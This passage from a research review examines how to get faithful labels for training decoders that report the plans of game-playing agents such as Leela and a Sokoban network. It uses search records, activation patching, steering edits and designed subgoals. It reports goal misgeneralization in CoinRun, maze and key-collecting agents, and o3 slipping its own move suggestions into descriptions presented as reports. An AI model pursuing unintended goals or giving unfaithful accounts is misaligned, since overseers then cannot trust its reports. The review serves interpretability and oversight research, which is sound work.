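| o3, no description | 0.480 | 0.387 |
| o3, description by a language model | 0.722 | 0.619 |
| Students, no description | 0.452 | 0.437 |
| Students, description by a language model | 0.604 | 0.513 |
| Students, solution from the manual | 0.573 | 0.531 |

With the model's description, o3 played the main line perfectly, but its score fell by about a tenth of a point when the opponent could leave that line. Students scored slightly lower with the manual's solutions than with the model's descriptions on the main line, and slightly higher off it, but scores varied so much between students that these differences may not mean much. The model had received the replies to all three opponent moves and still failed to convey some of them. A decoder's training on principal variations would not include the replies to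 moves off the main line, so the decoder could describe the main line perfectly without representing any of the agent's plans for other opponent moves.

In the same study, a language model supplied chess knowledge of its own. In one condition, o3 received only the position and a few theme words such as "fork", and wrote a description for a weaker model, gpt-oss-120b. The weaker model scored 0.195 with no help, 0.320 with the theme words alone and 0.475 with o3's description. When Cui and colleagues read the descriptions, they found that o3 had partly been suggesting concrete moves of its own instead of putting the themes into words. The descriptions helped the weaker model, but they would have misled anyone who took them for a report of what o3 was given. A chess decoder can likewise add its own knowledge to what it reads.

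### Search labels for a bare network

If the agent moves after a single pass, the tree comes from a different, stronger player built around the same network. In the example, the search label is A, but the network without search prefers B. A decoder that accurately reported this preference would give A a probability of 0.2 and have a loss of 1.6, while one that ignored the preference, worked out that A is better and gave it 0.9 would have a loss of only 0.1.

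How often this happens depends on how well the network has learned to imitate its search. Because it is trained to do this, the two probably agree on the best move in most positions. They must sometimes disagree, though, because search makes the program much stronger. Harini S I and colleagues rate the Leela network that LLAMIA reads at about 2,810 Elo without search and about 3,300 with a search of 1,000 nodes. By the standard Elo formula, the version with search would score about 94% against the version without it. The researchers add that the activations LLAMIA receives do not contain the benefit of the search.

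A network trained to imitate search may have learned to look ahead by itself, and there is evidence that Leela does so in some positions. Its internal line might then resemble the search's, but the training gives little reason to expect a close match beyond the first move. The two heads learn only from the visit counts at the top of the tree and the result of the game, never from the principal variation or the rejected branches. So if a researcher keeps only the positions where the search and the bare network choose the same move, the first move of each label will be right, but the rest of the line will still come from the search.

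### Concepts from chosen and rejected lines

Search records can also help researchers find concepts inside the network. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, used AlphaZero's search to look for chess ideas that people might not know, then taught them to four grandmasters. Their 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, which explains the method, defines a plan as a deliberate sequence of actions, meaning one with a reason behind it. It assumes that the reason consists of one or more concepts, such as making the pieces more active. The tree doesn't contain the reason, so the researchers inferred it by comparing the lines AlphaZero chose with lines it rejected.

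For each position, they took the chosen line and a line with a worse value or fewer visits. They ran the positions from both lines through the network and recorded the activations at each depth *t*, which are **z**ₜ⁺ for the chosen line and **z**ₜ⁻ for the rejected one. Then they looked for a vector **v** such that

$$\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{z}_t^{+} \;\ge\; \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{z}_t^{-}\qquad\text{for every depth } t \le T,$$

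where *T* is the length of the line. The method favours vectors with few non-zero entries. If **v** represents piece activity, for example, the inequality means that the pieces are at least as active at every step of the chosen line as in the rejected one. For plans that prevent something, the inequality is reversed. Rejected lines that branch off later in the sequence narrow down the possible vectors. If both lines have similar values and visit counts, AlphaZero may have chosen between them arbitrarily, so the method can leave out such pairs.

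Schut and colleagues next tested the vectors by training an earlier version of AlphaZero, one that rarely chose the same move as the final version, on positions that exemplified a concept. They checked whether it then found the final version's move in new positions of the same kind, which eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. They then tested whether AlphaZero's games express a concept better than human games do. This removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 candidates.

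The four grandmasters tried to solve positions before and after studying AlphaZero's moves in examples of a concept, and all four got better at finding AlphaZero's moves. In one example, most players would continue an attack on the kingside by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to c1 to regroup on the queenside.

For plan labels, the comparison offers a possible reason for the choice and a place in the activations to look for it, which a principal variation does not. But the inequality holds for anything that accompanies the better line, including side effects that played no part in AlphaZero's choice. The later tests don't exclude these side effects, because the student network and the grandmasters succeed by choosing AlphaZero's move. A concept therefore passes if it helps them find that move, whether or not it was AlphaZero's reason. The vector also has no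 name, and "regrouping on the queenside" is a description of the line by a person who knows chess.

### Where the chess decoders get their lines

QUEEN's answers include a principal variation, so Bhaskar and colleagues needed labels for continuations. Instead of taking these from Leela, they first asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse 15,000 positions. Each analysis contained a best move, a principal variation, three promising moves, an evaluation and an explanation in prose. They kept the 8,602 analyses whose recommended move was legal and, according to Stockfish, lowered the expected win rate by no more than ten percentage points.

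In the seven rounds of self-improvement that followed, Stockfish supervised QUEEN's own analyses. If Stockfish rated all three of QUEEN's candidate moves as mistakes, its choice replaced the worst one. Another language model, Qwen3.8-27B, merged the analyses of the three resulting positions into one. The merged analysis became a training example only if Stockfish rated its line better than QUEEN's original line at the first point where the two differed. A typical round yielded about 250,000 examples.

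This is a good way to get strong lines. On 1,000 positions from human games, 66.6% of QUEEN's lines contained no mistake, compared with 63.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 61.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol at high reasoning effort. But the filter compares each line with Stockfish's evaluation, not with what Leela would play.

Stockfish can reject a line because it contains a bad move, but it can't detect a false statement about the purpose of a good move. A language model acting as judge gave QUEEN 2.76 out of 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3.61 for their use of chess concepts, which included whether they captured the intention behind each move. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that invented motifs can remain after the merging step and reappear in the next round.

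Bhaskar and colleagues also measured how often QUEEN recommends Leela's move, using 1,000 positions with at least five moves whose expected win rate was within 3% of the best. QUEEN chose Leela's move in 46.2% of them, another of Leela's top five moves in 39.1%, and a move outside the top five in 14.7%. The 53.8% disagreement is evidence against QUEEN copying Leela's policy head and adding an explanation afterwards, which the researchers wanted to rule out. But it is a problem for anyone who wants QUEEN to report Leela's plan, because such a report has to begin with Leela's move, and in more than half of these positions QUEEN explains a different one. The positions are an extreme sample, since a choice among five nearly equal moves is hard to predict, and agreement is presumably higher where one move is clearly best. However, a report would be most informative in positions like these, because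 the board alone doesn't settle what the agent will do.

LLAMIA's first labels are closer to its agent, because they are Leela's own moves. Harini S I and colleagues mention self-play as the source of these labels in their main text, but their appendix describes 5 million positions from a Lichess database that Leela processed in a single pass. If the appendix is right, the labels record exactly what the network would play without search. Each label covers only one move, though.

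In the second stage of training, LLAMIA is rewarded on tasks whose answers come from people. It has to predict human moves, comment on games, estimate how difficult or interesting players found a puzzle, and explain why a player made a move. Some of the explanations it has to match describe the player's own plan, such as a comment that a capture would fork two pieces and win the queen.

Harini S I and colleagues trained a control that is close to a board-only baseline, using the same language model with 32 tokens from an ordinary board encoder in place of Leela's activations. The control predicted 39% of human moves on their main test and scored 0.29 on commentary, while LLAMIA predicted 53% and scored 0.75. Leela's activations are therefore useful for these tasks. Since the tasks are about human players and their games, the result doesn't show that LLAMIA can report what Leela would do.

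How LLAMIA uses Leela also varies with the reward. A language model sorted LLAMIA's behaviour into five strategies. When LLAMIA plays chess, it follows Leela's recommendation 65% of the time. When it predicts human moves, its most common strategy, at 48%, is to consult Leela and then choose a different move, which makes sense because people often don't play Leela's move. For commentary, the most common strategy, at 40%, is to play a hypothetical move, have Leela process the new position and compare the two. LLAMIA is then doing a small search, with Leela as the evaluator. The line in its commentary may be good, and Leela's activations may have influenced every step, even if Leela did not represent that line in the original position.

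### Strong play and faithful reports

A chess decoder's playing strength measures the quality of its recommendations but is weak evidence that its reports are faithful. Suppose B in the earlier example is a mistake that the bare network is about to play, perhaps because it has missed a defence. A faithful report would name B and give the mistaken idea behind it. Stockfish would score that report poorly, and a filter like QUEEN's would tend to remove it from the training data. A decoder that recommended A and explained it well would score better. Selecting for good chess therefore works against faithful reports when the agent is wrong, which is probably when people most want to know what it was planning.

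QUEEN has hardly any chess knowledge of its own and plays far worse without Leela. When Bhaskar and colleagues replaced Leela's activations with a written list of the pieces, the model made a first move without a mistake in only 9.7% of tactical puzzles after the first round of explanations, compared with 73.9% for the full system. This is good evidence that QUEEN uses what Leela computes, but it doesn't show that Leela has a plan, because Leela's threats and evaluations would help a decoder find strong moves either way.

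Another of their experiments shows that playing strength depends little on whose reasons the labels contain. They replaced GPT-5.6 Sol's explanations with text that a program generated from an older, handwritten version of Stockfish's evaluation. After three rounds of self-improvement, this version reached an estimated rating of 2497, compared with 2346 for the version trained on GPT-5.6 Sol's explanations. Both versions read the same frozen Leela network and learned to play well from explanations that were not based on Leela's reasons.

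A better agent doesn't automatically make a decoder more faithful. Harini S I and colleagues trained LLAMIA on several Leela networks, and its average score rose from 38.7 with a network rated about 2000 to 56.9 with the strongest. The score came from tasks that test understanding of chess, so a stronger network helps. If the task were to report the network's plans, a weak network wouldn't have to be a handicap, because a decoder can report a bad plan as accurately as a good one.

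Search records are still useful for testing a decoder that reads a bare network, provided the search doesn't supply the labels. A researcher can search many positions and keep those where the search and the bare network choose different moves. The policy head gives the bare network's move exactly, and that move is the correct answer to "Which move is the network going to play?" even when it is the worse one. A decoder that works out good chess from the position will tend to name the search's move instead. If it keeps doing so, it can't be reporting the network's plan, however good the moves are. A decoder can name the network's move just by reading the policy head, so a correct answer doesn't show that it can report what the network plans to do afterwards.

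## Interventions on the agent as labels and as checks

Besides observing an agent through game records and search trees, researchers can change some of its activations mid-run and see what it does next. In the two-key maze, suppose a decoder outputs at the third step that the agent plans to fetch key A. If some pattern in the activations is that plan, replacing it with the pattern for key B should make the agent turn right at the fork and change the decoder's answer to key B.

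An edit like this also makes a board-only baseline more informative, because the activations no longer depend on the position alone. After the edit, the same maze goes with two different sets of activations, and a baseline given only the maze has to produce the same answer for both.

| Agent's later actions | Decoder's answer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Change to match the edit | Changes to match the edit | The decoder reads a representation that guides the agent |
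| Change to match the edit | Stays the same | The decoder works out its answer from the position, or reads something else |
| Stay the same | Changes to match the edit | The decoder reads something the agent doesn't act on, such as a rejected candidate |
| Stay the same | Stays the same | The edit was too weak or in the wrong place |

These explanations assume that the edit changes the plan and nothing else, which is difficult to guarantee.

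### Steering the Sokoban agent

Bush and colleagues tested the agent's side of this. Their probes have one vector of 32 numbers for each hindsight label, such as "left" or "never". To make the agent represent a square as having label *k*, they add the vector for that label to the activations on the square:

$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k$$

Here *g* is the list of 32 numbers that one layer stores for the square at (*x*, *y*), and *w*ₖ is the probe's vector.

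The experiment used 200 levels of each of two types, made by rotating and reflecting 25 handmade ones. In the first type, all the boxes and targets are in one part of the board, and the agent can walk there by a short route or a long one. In the second, three boxes are already next to targets, and the agent can push the fourth to its target by a short route or a long one. Without the intervention, the agent takes the short route. The intervention adds the "never" vector to squares on the short route at every step. It also adds a single direction vector to the first square of the long route or to the fourth box's starting square, until the agent has made the corresponding move. The intervention succeeds only if the agent takes the long route and still solves the level.

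| Layer edited | Agent's path, probe vectors | Agent's path, random vectors | Box route, probe vectors | Box route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors come from untrained probes and have about the same length as the real ones. Their success rates are surprisingly high, and vary so much that at least one of the five random sets must have sent the agent down the long path in most levels. This is probably because the agent has only two paths, so any vector that steers it away from the short one may send it down the long one. The most convincing result is therefore the one for box routes in layer 3, where random vectors almost never worked.

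The direction vector is also more informative than the "never" vectors because it marks one square and the agent has to find the rest of the long route itself. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the probes display a different route four steps after the edit begins, including squares nobody edited. The agent seems to have made a new plan that includes the implanted step.

### Reading the plan from the network's own channels

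In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied another network of the same design. They also found a representation that affects the agent's behaviour, and it predicts actions about 50 steps ahead. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later analysed that network in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* and showed that probes aren't needed to find its plan.

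The network has 96 channels, 32 in each of three layers, and each channel stores one number for every square. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all of them by hand and found 59 "path channels". If a channel for "box goes right" is highly active on d4, for example, the agent will push a box right from d4. Some of these channels are for moves in the next ten steps or so, and others for later moves. When two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel stores the second push until the first box has gone. The network therefore stores some of the order of its moves, which the square-by-square hindsight labels leave out.

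Taufeeque and colleagues tested the channels by erasing what they had stored from earlier steps and letting the network recompute it from the current board. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6 percentage points when they did this to the path channels and by 10.5 points when they did it to the other 37 channels. Doing it to a random 37 of the path channels still lowered the share by 41.3 points, so the difference isn't just due to the number of channels.

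They also edited channels to make the agent take a chosen action instead of its own:

| What they edited | How often the agent took the chosen action |
|---|---|
| Channels for the next action, pooled over the board | 99.7% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Probe vectors for box movement | 82.5% |
| Probe vectors for agent movement | 20.7% |

The agent-movement channels score lower partly because they matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box. The highest-scoring channels contain only the next action and are the least like a plan. This kind of test measures control over one action, so it can't identify a plan by itself. A test for a plan has to follow the agent for several steps, as Bush and colleagues did.

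The network's weights also show how a candidate route becomes the plan. Taufeeque and colleagues built a level where a box can reach its target by going down and then right, or right and then down. Both routes appear in the channels at first. The stronger route then suppresses the weaker one through connections between the channels for different directions, and after a step or two only one is left. When the researchers cut the connections between the down and right channels, both routes stayed active.

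For this network, a program could therefore produce plan labels without waiting for the episode to end. It could answer "Which way does the agent plan to push a box off d4?" by looking up the most active box-movement channel on d4. The labels would be as good as the interpretation of the channels, which Taufeeque and colleagues checked by intervention and partly replicated in four more networks. But a decoder trained on these labels would only put into words what the program had already found. It would be more useful if it also worked on agents whose channels nobody had identified, but there is no obvious reason to expect that from a decoder trained on one frozen network.

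### Activation patching in Leela

In chess, researchers have mostly used activation patching, which replaces some activations with those from a different board position. Jenner and colleagues applied it to puzzles with a single winning line. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White mates by moving a rook to h4. They call these the first, second and third moves.

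For each puzzle, they made a second board with a small change, such as one piece removed. They chose changes that altered Leela's preferred move but had little effect on a weaker network, so that simple rules of thumb would tend to miss the difference. Then they ran Leela on the original board while replacing the activations for one square in one layer with those from the second board.

In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the changed square and the first move's target, the largest effect from any other square averaged 0.55. One attention head carries information from the third move's square to the first move's. Setting that connection to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, and had a much larger effect than removing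 the head's other 4,095 connections together.

This is good evidence that Leela's choice of the knight move depends on something it has computed about h4, but weaker evidence about Leela's plans in general. Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that Leela solves and assumed that, if it looks ahead, it looks along the winning line. They point out that look-ahead along another line would be hard to demonstrate without knowing that line.

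*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the method to the fifth and seventh moves. Patching the fifth move's square had an effect in most types of puzzle, though in some it was hardly noticeable. A probe could read the seventh move's square only slightly better from the trained network than from an untrained one. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues found is most important when the opponent captures on the square the first move went to. Cruz also examined 609 puzzles to see whether the network considers alternative lines. Corrupting the squares of one line often made it choose the other.

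For the opponent's moves, the second and fourth in the sequence, probes could find some information, but patching the moves' squares had no significant direct effect unless one of the player's own moves went to the same square. A patching test might therefore find nothing even when a decoder correctly reports the reply Leela predicts. Cruz notes that patching can miss indirect effects, so this result doesn't show that the reply has no effect on Leela's choice of move.

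### Tracing what counts for and against a move

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, trained replacement layers that break each step of a Leela network's computation into features, most of them inactive in any given position. The layers learned these features without labels, and the researchers worked out afterwards what many of them respond to. They then removed features one at a time to find out which ones affect a given move and which ones affect each other.

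In the main example from Lin and colleagues, White can give mate at once by taking on h7 with the queen. The network gives this move a probability of 28.8%, below the 35.8% it gives a pawn capture on g7. The mate works because a bishop on d3 protects the queen on h7. When the researchers blocked the three features that carry this information from d3 to h7, the probability of the mate fell only to 23.4%, apparently because other features carry it too. The mate also depends on a black rook not defending h7. Copying the feature for "the rook defends this square" onto h7 reduced the probability of the mate to 9.3%.

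They also compared the hundred most important features for the network's top two moves. By their overlap measure, about 13% were the same, and only about 3% when the network was confident in its choice. This low overlap would help anyone who wants to alter one candidate move without affecting the other. But each set of features relates to a single move, and knowing why the network favors a capture on h7 is not enough to establish what it plans to play afterwards.

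### Look-ahead that the network doesn't follow

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found positions where Leela looks ahead correctly and then plays something else. They applied the policy head to the activations of each layer in turn, as if the remaining layers had added nothing. In many puzzles, a middle or late layer favoured the winning move but the final output didn't. Using nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, against 23,601 that Leela solves.

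In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the winning line includes a sacrifice, and Leela usually picks a quiet move instead. Its look-ahead still seems to work. A probe found the third move of the winning line with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. Cutting the connection that Jenner and colleagues identified lowered the probability of the winning move here too, from 5.8% to 1.0% in one example.

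Sandmann and colleagues attribute the forgetting to a learned preference for safe play, which suits most positions but not these. To test this, they steered the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, and it then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. This makes their explanation plausible, but with the same edit the network also solved about a third of the puzzles in a general test set that had not been solved by any layer. So the edit may have recovered some solutions by making play more aggressive in general, rather than by removing whatever had overridden the look-ahead.

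In these positions, Leela's activations contain the sacrifice as a worked-out line, but Leela isn't going to play it. Under the definition used here, the sacrifice is a candidate rather than a plan, so a decoder that reports it as Leela's plan is wrong. Search labels would encourage this mistake, since a search with Leela's training settings gives the winning move 93.1% of its visits on average.

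### Checking a decoder with an edit

The same edits can test a language decoder. Suppose the decoder's output for the Sokoban agent is that it plans to push the fourth box along the short route. We add the vectors for the long route, let the agent take a step or two, and run the decoder again. If the agent now pushes the box the long way but the decoder still outputs the short route, the decoder isn't reading the plan that guides the agent.

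If the decoder's answer does change, we have to rule out other explanations. The edit might have made it misread the board. For example, it might mistake the "never" vectors on the short route for a wall, and an outcome predictor would then predict the long route. Questions about the board can expose this, because their correct answers haven't changed. A decoder that still gets the walls and boxes right, but changes its answer about the route, has probably responded to the plan. Asking about an unedited part of the route also helps, as does repeating the test with random vectors of the same length.

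This check needs a representation that researchers have already found and can alter. They have one in Sokoban. In Leela, they can disturb a line of moves but can't yet insert one of their choosing as reliably.

### Implanting a plan to get its label

An edit that reliably gives the agent a plan also gives us the label, because we chose the plan. The recipe for Sokoban might go as follows:

1. Take a level with two good routes and toss a coin to choose route A or B.
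2. Edit the activations to implant the chosen route.
3. Let the agent compute for a few more rounds, then save the activations from squares that the edit didn't touch.
4. Train the decoder to name the chosen route.

The coin makes the label independent of the board. A model that sees only the board can do no better than assign each route a probability of one half, which gives an average loss of log 2 (about 0.69). A lower loss on new levels must therefore come from the activations. Hindsight labels and search records don't give this guarantee.

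Step 3 is meant to keep the decoder from learning to recognise the added vector. If it did, it would name the route correctly without reading a plan, and would have nothing to recognise in an unedited agent. On untouched squares, any difference between A and B is something the agent computed itself. The decoder still has to pass a test on unedited agents before we can put much trust in its answers. We could ask it for the plan, erase the route it names, and see whether the agent changes course.

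Bush and colleagues' box edits in layer 3 successfully implanted a route 80.6% of the time, so about a fifth of the "long route" labels would be wrong or at least doubtful. We could discard the runs in which the agent didn't follow the implanted route. The path the agent took would then determine which runs we keep, but the coin would still determine their labels. Random vectors led to the long route in 4.1% of levels, so if they are a fair guide to accidental successes, perhaps one in twenty of the remaining labels would be accidental.

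One can sometimes implant a plan in an agent with memory by changing what it sees, without editing its activations. Bush and colleagues' agent sometimes kept to its old route after they removed a wall. If we show one copy of the agent a board with the wall and then remove the wall, and show another copy the board without the wall from the start, the two may end up on the same board with different plans. The baseline must not see the earlier boards, because it could guess the plan from them.

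Implanted plans are harder to confirm in a bare chess network because it has no memory between moves. Suppose we patch Leela's activations to implant a plan to sacrifice a knight and then mate with a rook. Leela plays the knight move, Black replies, and Leela processes the new board from scratch, without the patch. If it then plays the rook move, that may just be because the move is good. So we can verify the first move of an implanted line, but later moves are weak evidence that the patch implanted the rest.

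### Training on the measured effects of edits

Researchers can also use the result of an intervention as the label, instead of the plan they tried to implant. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) does this for language models. In one task, a model completes "Paris is the capital of", and the researchers replace some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of". They record whether the answer changes and what it changes to. Another language model, the explainer, learns to predict this result from the text, the replacement activations and where they are inserted.

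Such a label is ground truth because it records the result of an experiment. When Li and colleagues trained a copy of Qwen3-8B to explain Qwen3-8B, it predicted the result exactly in 64.0% of cases. A Llama model of the same size, with the same training, did so in 54.1% of cases, and an untrained Qwen in 5.0%. Li and colleagues had balanced the data so that the answer stayed the same in half the cases, so always predicting "no change" might do much better than 5%. Another task was to predict whether removing a hint from a multiple-choice question would change the model's answer. The trained Qwen was exactly right 83.4% of the time and the trained Llama 58.1%.

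Qwen's advantage is a problem for chess decoders, which can't be copies of the agent they read. In a further experiment, a 70-billion-parameter Llama described the smaller Llama's features much better when the researchers first trained the connection between the two models to align their activations. Researchers can't do quite the same for Leela and a language model, because there is no text that both could process.

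For the Sokoban agent, a question might be "If we added the 'never' vector on d4, where would the agent push this box?" A program could make the edit, run the agent and record the answer. Reading the planned route would help a decoder answer, because an edit on d4 is more likely to matter if the route goes through d4. But the decoder could also guess the route from the board, so the best levels would again be ones with several equally good routes. And it could learn to predict the effects of edits without being able to answer "What is the agent planning?", a question it wasn't trained on.

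*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) uses measured outcomes both to test explanations and to train models. An investigating model looks for odd behaviour in another model's responses and edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Gemma misstated the range of a function called `randomNum(max, min)` in 26 of 30 attempts. When the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30. The explanation that the parameter names caused the error predicts this drop.

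Karvonen and colleagues then gave a strong language model the transcripts and asked it to predict whether particular edits would change the behaviour. Activation oracles and two other tools that read activations didn't improve its predictions. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the thing edited and the behaviour, but one tool's output explicitly described the first as a cause of the second for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. A chess decoder could fail in the same way if its output mentioned "queen", "h7" and "attack" without stating that the queen moves in order to attack h7.

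Models trained to predict the measured effects of edits on their own behaviour also improved on kinds of prompts they hadn't trained on. Training on the investigator's written explanations gave weaker and mixed results. Karvonen and colleagues don't treat those explanations as ground truth, because many are probably incomplete or partly wrong. This suggests that anyone training a plan decoder should prefer the recorded effects of edits to persuasive accounts of what the agent was doing.

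### Objections to evidence from interventions

Bush and colleagues' steering vectors came from hindsight labels, but I think the vectors' effects mostly resolve the concern that the experiment inherits the faults of those labels.

The labels only suggested which direction to try, and the experiment then made the agent take a route it would otherwise have avoided. A vector that only correlated with future moves wouldn't do that. Still, Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the probes found "a predictive, not causal representation", because the probes also put weight on channels that only correlate with the path. This conclusion seems too strong for the box probes, which did nearly as well as the channels, but it fits the agent-movement probes. Hindsight labels also restrict the search, since a probe can find only what its labels describe. Inspecting channels or extracting features without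 labels avoids this limit.

Edited activations may never occur naturally, so the agent's response to them might reveal nothing about how it normally works. Patching reduces this problem by using activations from real boards, although the mixture of two boards may itself be unnatural. The erasure test on the path channels also reduces it, because the network recomputes the missing values from the current board. The best check is to make the corresponding change on the real board and compare the results. In Lin and colleagues' mating position, removing White's pawn from g2 raises the probability of the mate from 28.8% to 91.7%. Leaving the pawn in place and deleting the feature that detects it has almost the same effect, raising the probability to 90.6%. Subtracting the bishop features at double strength lowers the probability to 0.7%, but this result is harder to interpret because no real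 board corresponds to the edit.

A representation can also affect behaviour without being a plan. Someone who expects rain takes an umbrella, and would leave it at home if we changed the expectation, but she isn't planning for it to rain. Similarly, the feature for the rook's defence of h7 changes Leela's move, but it describes the board. We can tell the two cases apart by how the agent responds. If we implant a plan to push the box right, the agent works to get the box to the right, and should try again if something knocks it off course. If we implant an expectation that Black will defend h7, Leela looks for a different move. This test distinguishes plans from forecasts about the opponent or the board, but not from forecasts that steer the agent's own actions, which count as plans anyway.

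Finally, a decoder may correctly report a candidate that the agent doesn't use. In a forgotten puzzle, its output might be "the network has considered a sacrifice". This would fail a check based only on the move Leela plays, because deleting the sacrifice wouldn't change that move. The check can instead measure the probability of the candidate's first move, which should still fall when a real candidate is deleted, as it did from 5.8% to 1.0% in the earlier example. Another option is to remove what competes with the candidate. In Sokoban, cutting the connections between directions left both routes active, and in Leela, steering against safe play often brought the sacrifice back. The questions "What is the agent planning?" and "What else did it consider?" therefore need different tests. Deleting the representation of a plan should change what the agent does, but for a candidate it may be enough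 that the move becomes less likely.

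## Environments where the designer sets the subgoals

Researchers can implant a plan only after they have found where the agent stores its plans. It might be easier to choose the agent's subgoals in advance and build the agent or its environment around them. For example, if a maze has a locked door and its only key is in the left branch, the designer knows that the agent has to go left first. Designers can set subgoals in four ways, and each gives them a different part of the missing label.

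### Four designs

In the simplest design, the designer tells the agent its goal, as Arghal and colleagues did when they prompted a language model to navigate grid mazes. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal square in all 100 runs. Arghal and colleagues then removed the door but left the now useless key. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. They suspect that it had learned during training to associate keys with progress in games. A label copied from the prompt would be "it is going to the goal square" throughout, which is probably wrong for some of those detours.

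Hierarchical reinforcement learning divides an agent into a part that chooses subgoals and a part that carries them out. *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lee and colleagues, 2022) introduced one such agent, Director. Its "manager" network chooses a new subgoal every eight steps, and its "worker" network earns reward only for getting close to that subgoal. The manager chooses each subgoal as a code with eight slots and eight possible values per slot, which allows about 16.8 million codes. Another network expands the code into a vector of 1,024 numbers, which Director can turn into a picture of the situation the worker should bring about. A program can save each subgoal as the manager chooses it, so nobody has to guess what the worker is trying to reach.

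The saved subgoal doesn't include the manager's reason for choosing it. In one maze, Director controls a four-legged robot that has to stand on a reward object. The manager first chooses a purple wall in the middle of the maze as the subgoal, then the object, and then a brown wall behind the object, which makes the robot step onto the object. "It is heading for the brown wall" is an exact label for the worker, but it leaves out the purpose of getting the robot onto the object. The manager also earns a small reward for choosing unfamiliar situations, so some subgoals may only serve exploration. The record also omits the subgoals that will follow the current one.

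Other hierarchical agents learn "options", which are sub-policies with a rule for when each one hands back control. Learned options often don't correspond to subgoals such as "fetch the key". According to *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of the field, the options learned by option-critic, a standard method, tend to shrink to single steps, or one option takes over for whole episodes. Liu and Jing (2026), in *When Do Options Help?*, found that adding options helped just as much when they forced every option to end after one step. The extra options worked more as spare policies than as subgoals, since they helped by lowering the chance that all the options would fail in the same state, from 59% to 4%.

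A designer can also set subgoals without dividing the agent into parts, by making the reward depend on doing things in order. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes a game called Keys and Chests, in which the agent earns a reward for each chest it opens and each chest uses up a key, so the designer knows that a key has to come before a chest. The agent was trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where every key was useful. In new mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half of them were useless. It sometimes even tried to reach the pictures of keys in the inventory display. The natural label during training would have been "it is getting a key to open a chest", but the agent had apparently learned to collect keys for their own sake.

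Finally, a designer can build a planner into the agent. The agents in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) have one component that proposes targets and another, the estimator, that can reject them. A program could record both the chosen target and the rejected ones. The estimator is learned, and it may wrongly treat an impossible target as reachable. The chosen target would still be a correct label for the agent's plan, because an agent can plan to do something impossible.

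A cleaner case would be a network whose weights a programmer wrote to carry out a known planning algorithm, but nobody seems to have tested a language decoder on one. In the Sokoban network that Taufeeque and colleagues analysed, by contrast, training produced the planner, and they had to discover it afterwards.

| Design | What the designer knows | What the designer still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
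| Goal given as input | What someone told the agent | Whether the agent acts on it |
| Subgoal chosen by a module | The current subgoal | Why the module chose it and what comes next |
| Reward for ordered steps | Which step has to come first | Whether the agent takes it for the sake of the later ones |
| Built-in planner | Which targets it considered and chose | Whether the rest of the agent follows the choice |

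### When the agent learns a different goal

The main objection to these labels is that the agent may learn a different goal from the one in the design. In goal misgeneralization, an agent remains competent in new surroundings but pursues something other than what its training rewarded. Langosco and colleagues gave the first demonstrations. In the platform game CoinRun, their agent earned 10 points for reaching a coin, which always lay at the right-hand end of the level during training. The label "It is trying to get the coin" would have fitted every training episode. When they moved the coin, however, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

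A moderately good score can hide this failure. *CoinRun* (2023), a later attempt to solve the problem, reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels. A program that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%, because the coin was often in its way, so the agent's score is weak evidence that it had partly learned the goal.

An agent can also learn a policy and a value estimate that reflect different goals. Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level passable and found that the agent walked through it all 114 times it got there. Its value estimate was highest just before the wall, so a decoder that read the estimate might report that the agent was trying to reach the wall, when its policy was to keep going right.

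More varied training helps a great deal. Agents did much better when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the CoinRun result and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level later found them anywhere.

Langosco and colleagues also trained a mouse to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the mouse tended to go to the corner. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) looked inside one of the trained networks and found that it pursues both goals, depending on the maze. In 5,000 mazes where the mouse has to choose between the cheese and the corner, three distances, such as the one from the fork to the cheese, predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether it would reach the cheese. Always predicting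 that it would was 71.4% accurate. The goal label therefore has to be set for each maze, because neither "cheese" nor "corner" is correct for the network as a whole.

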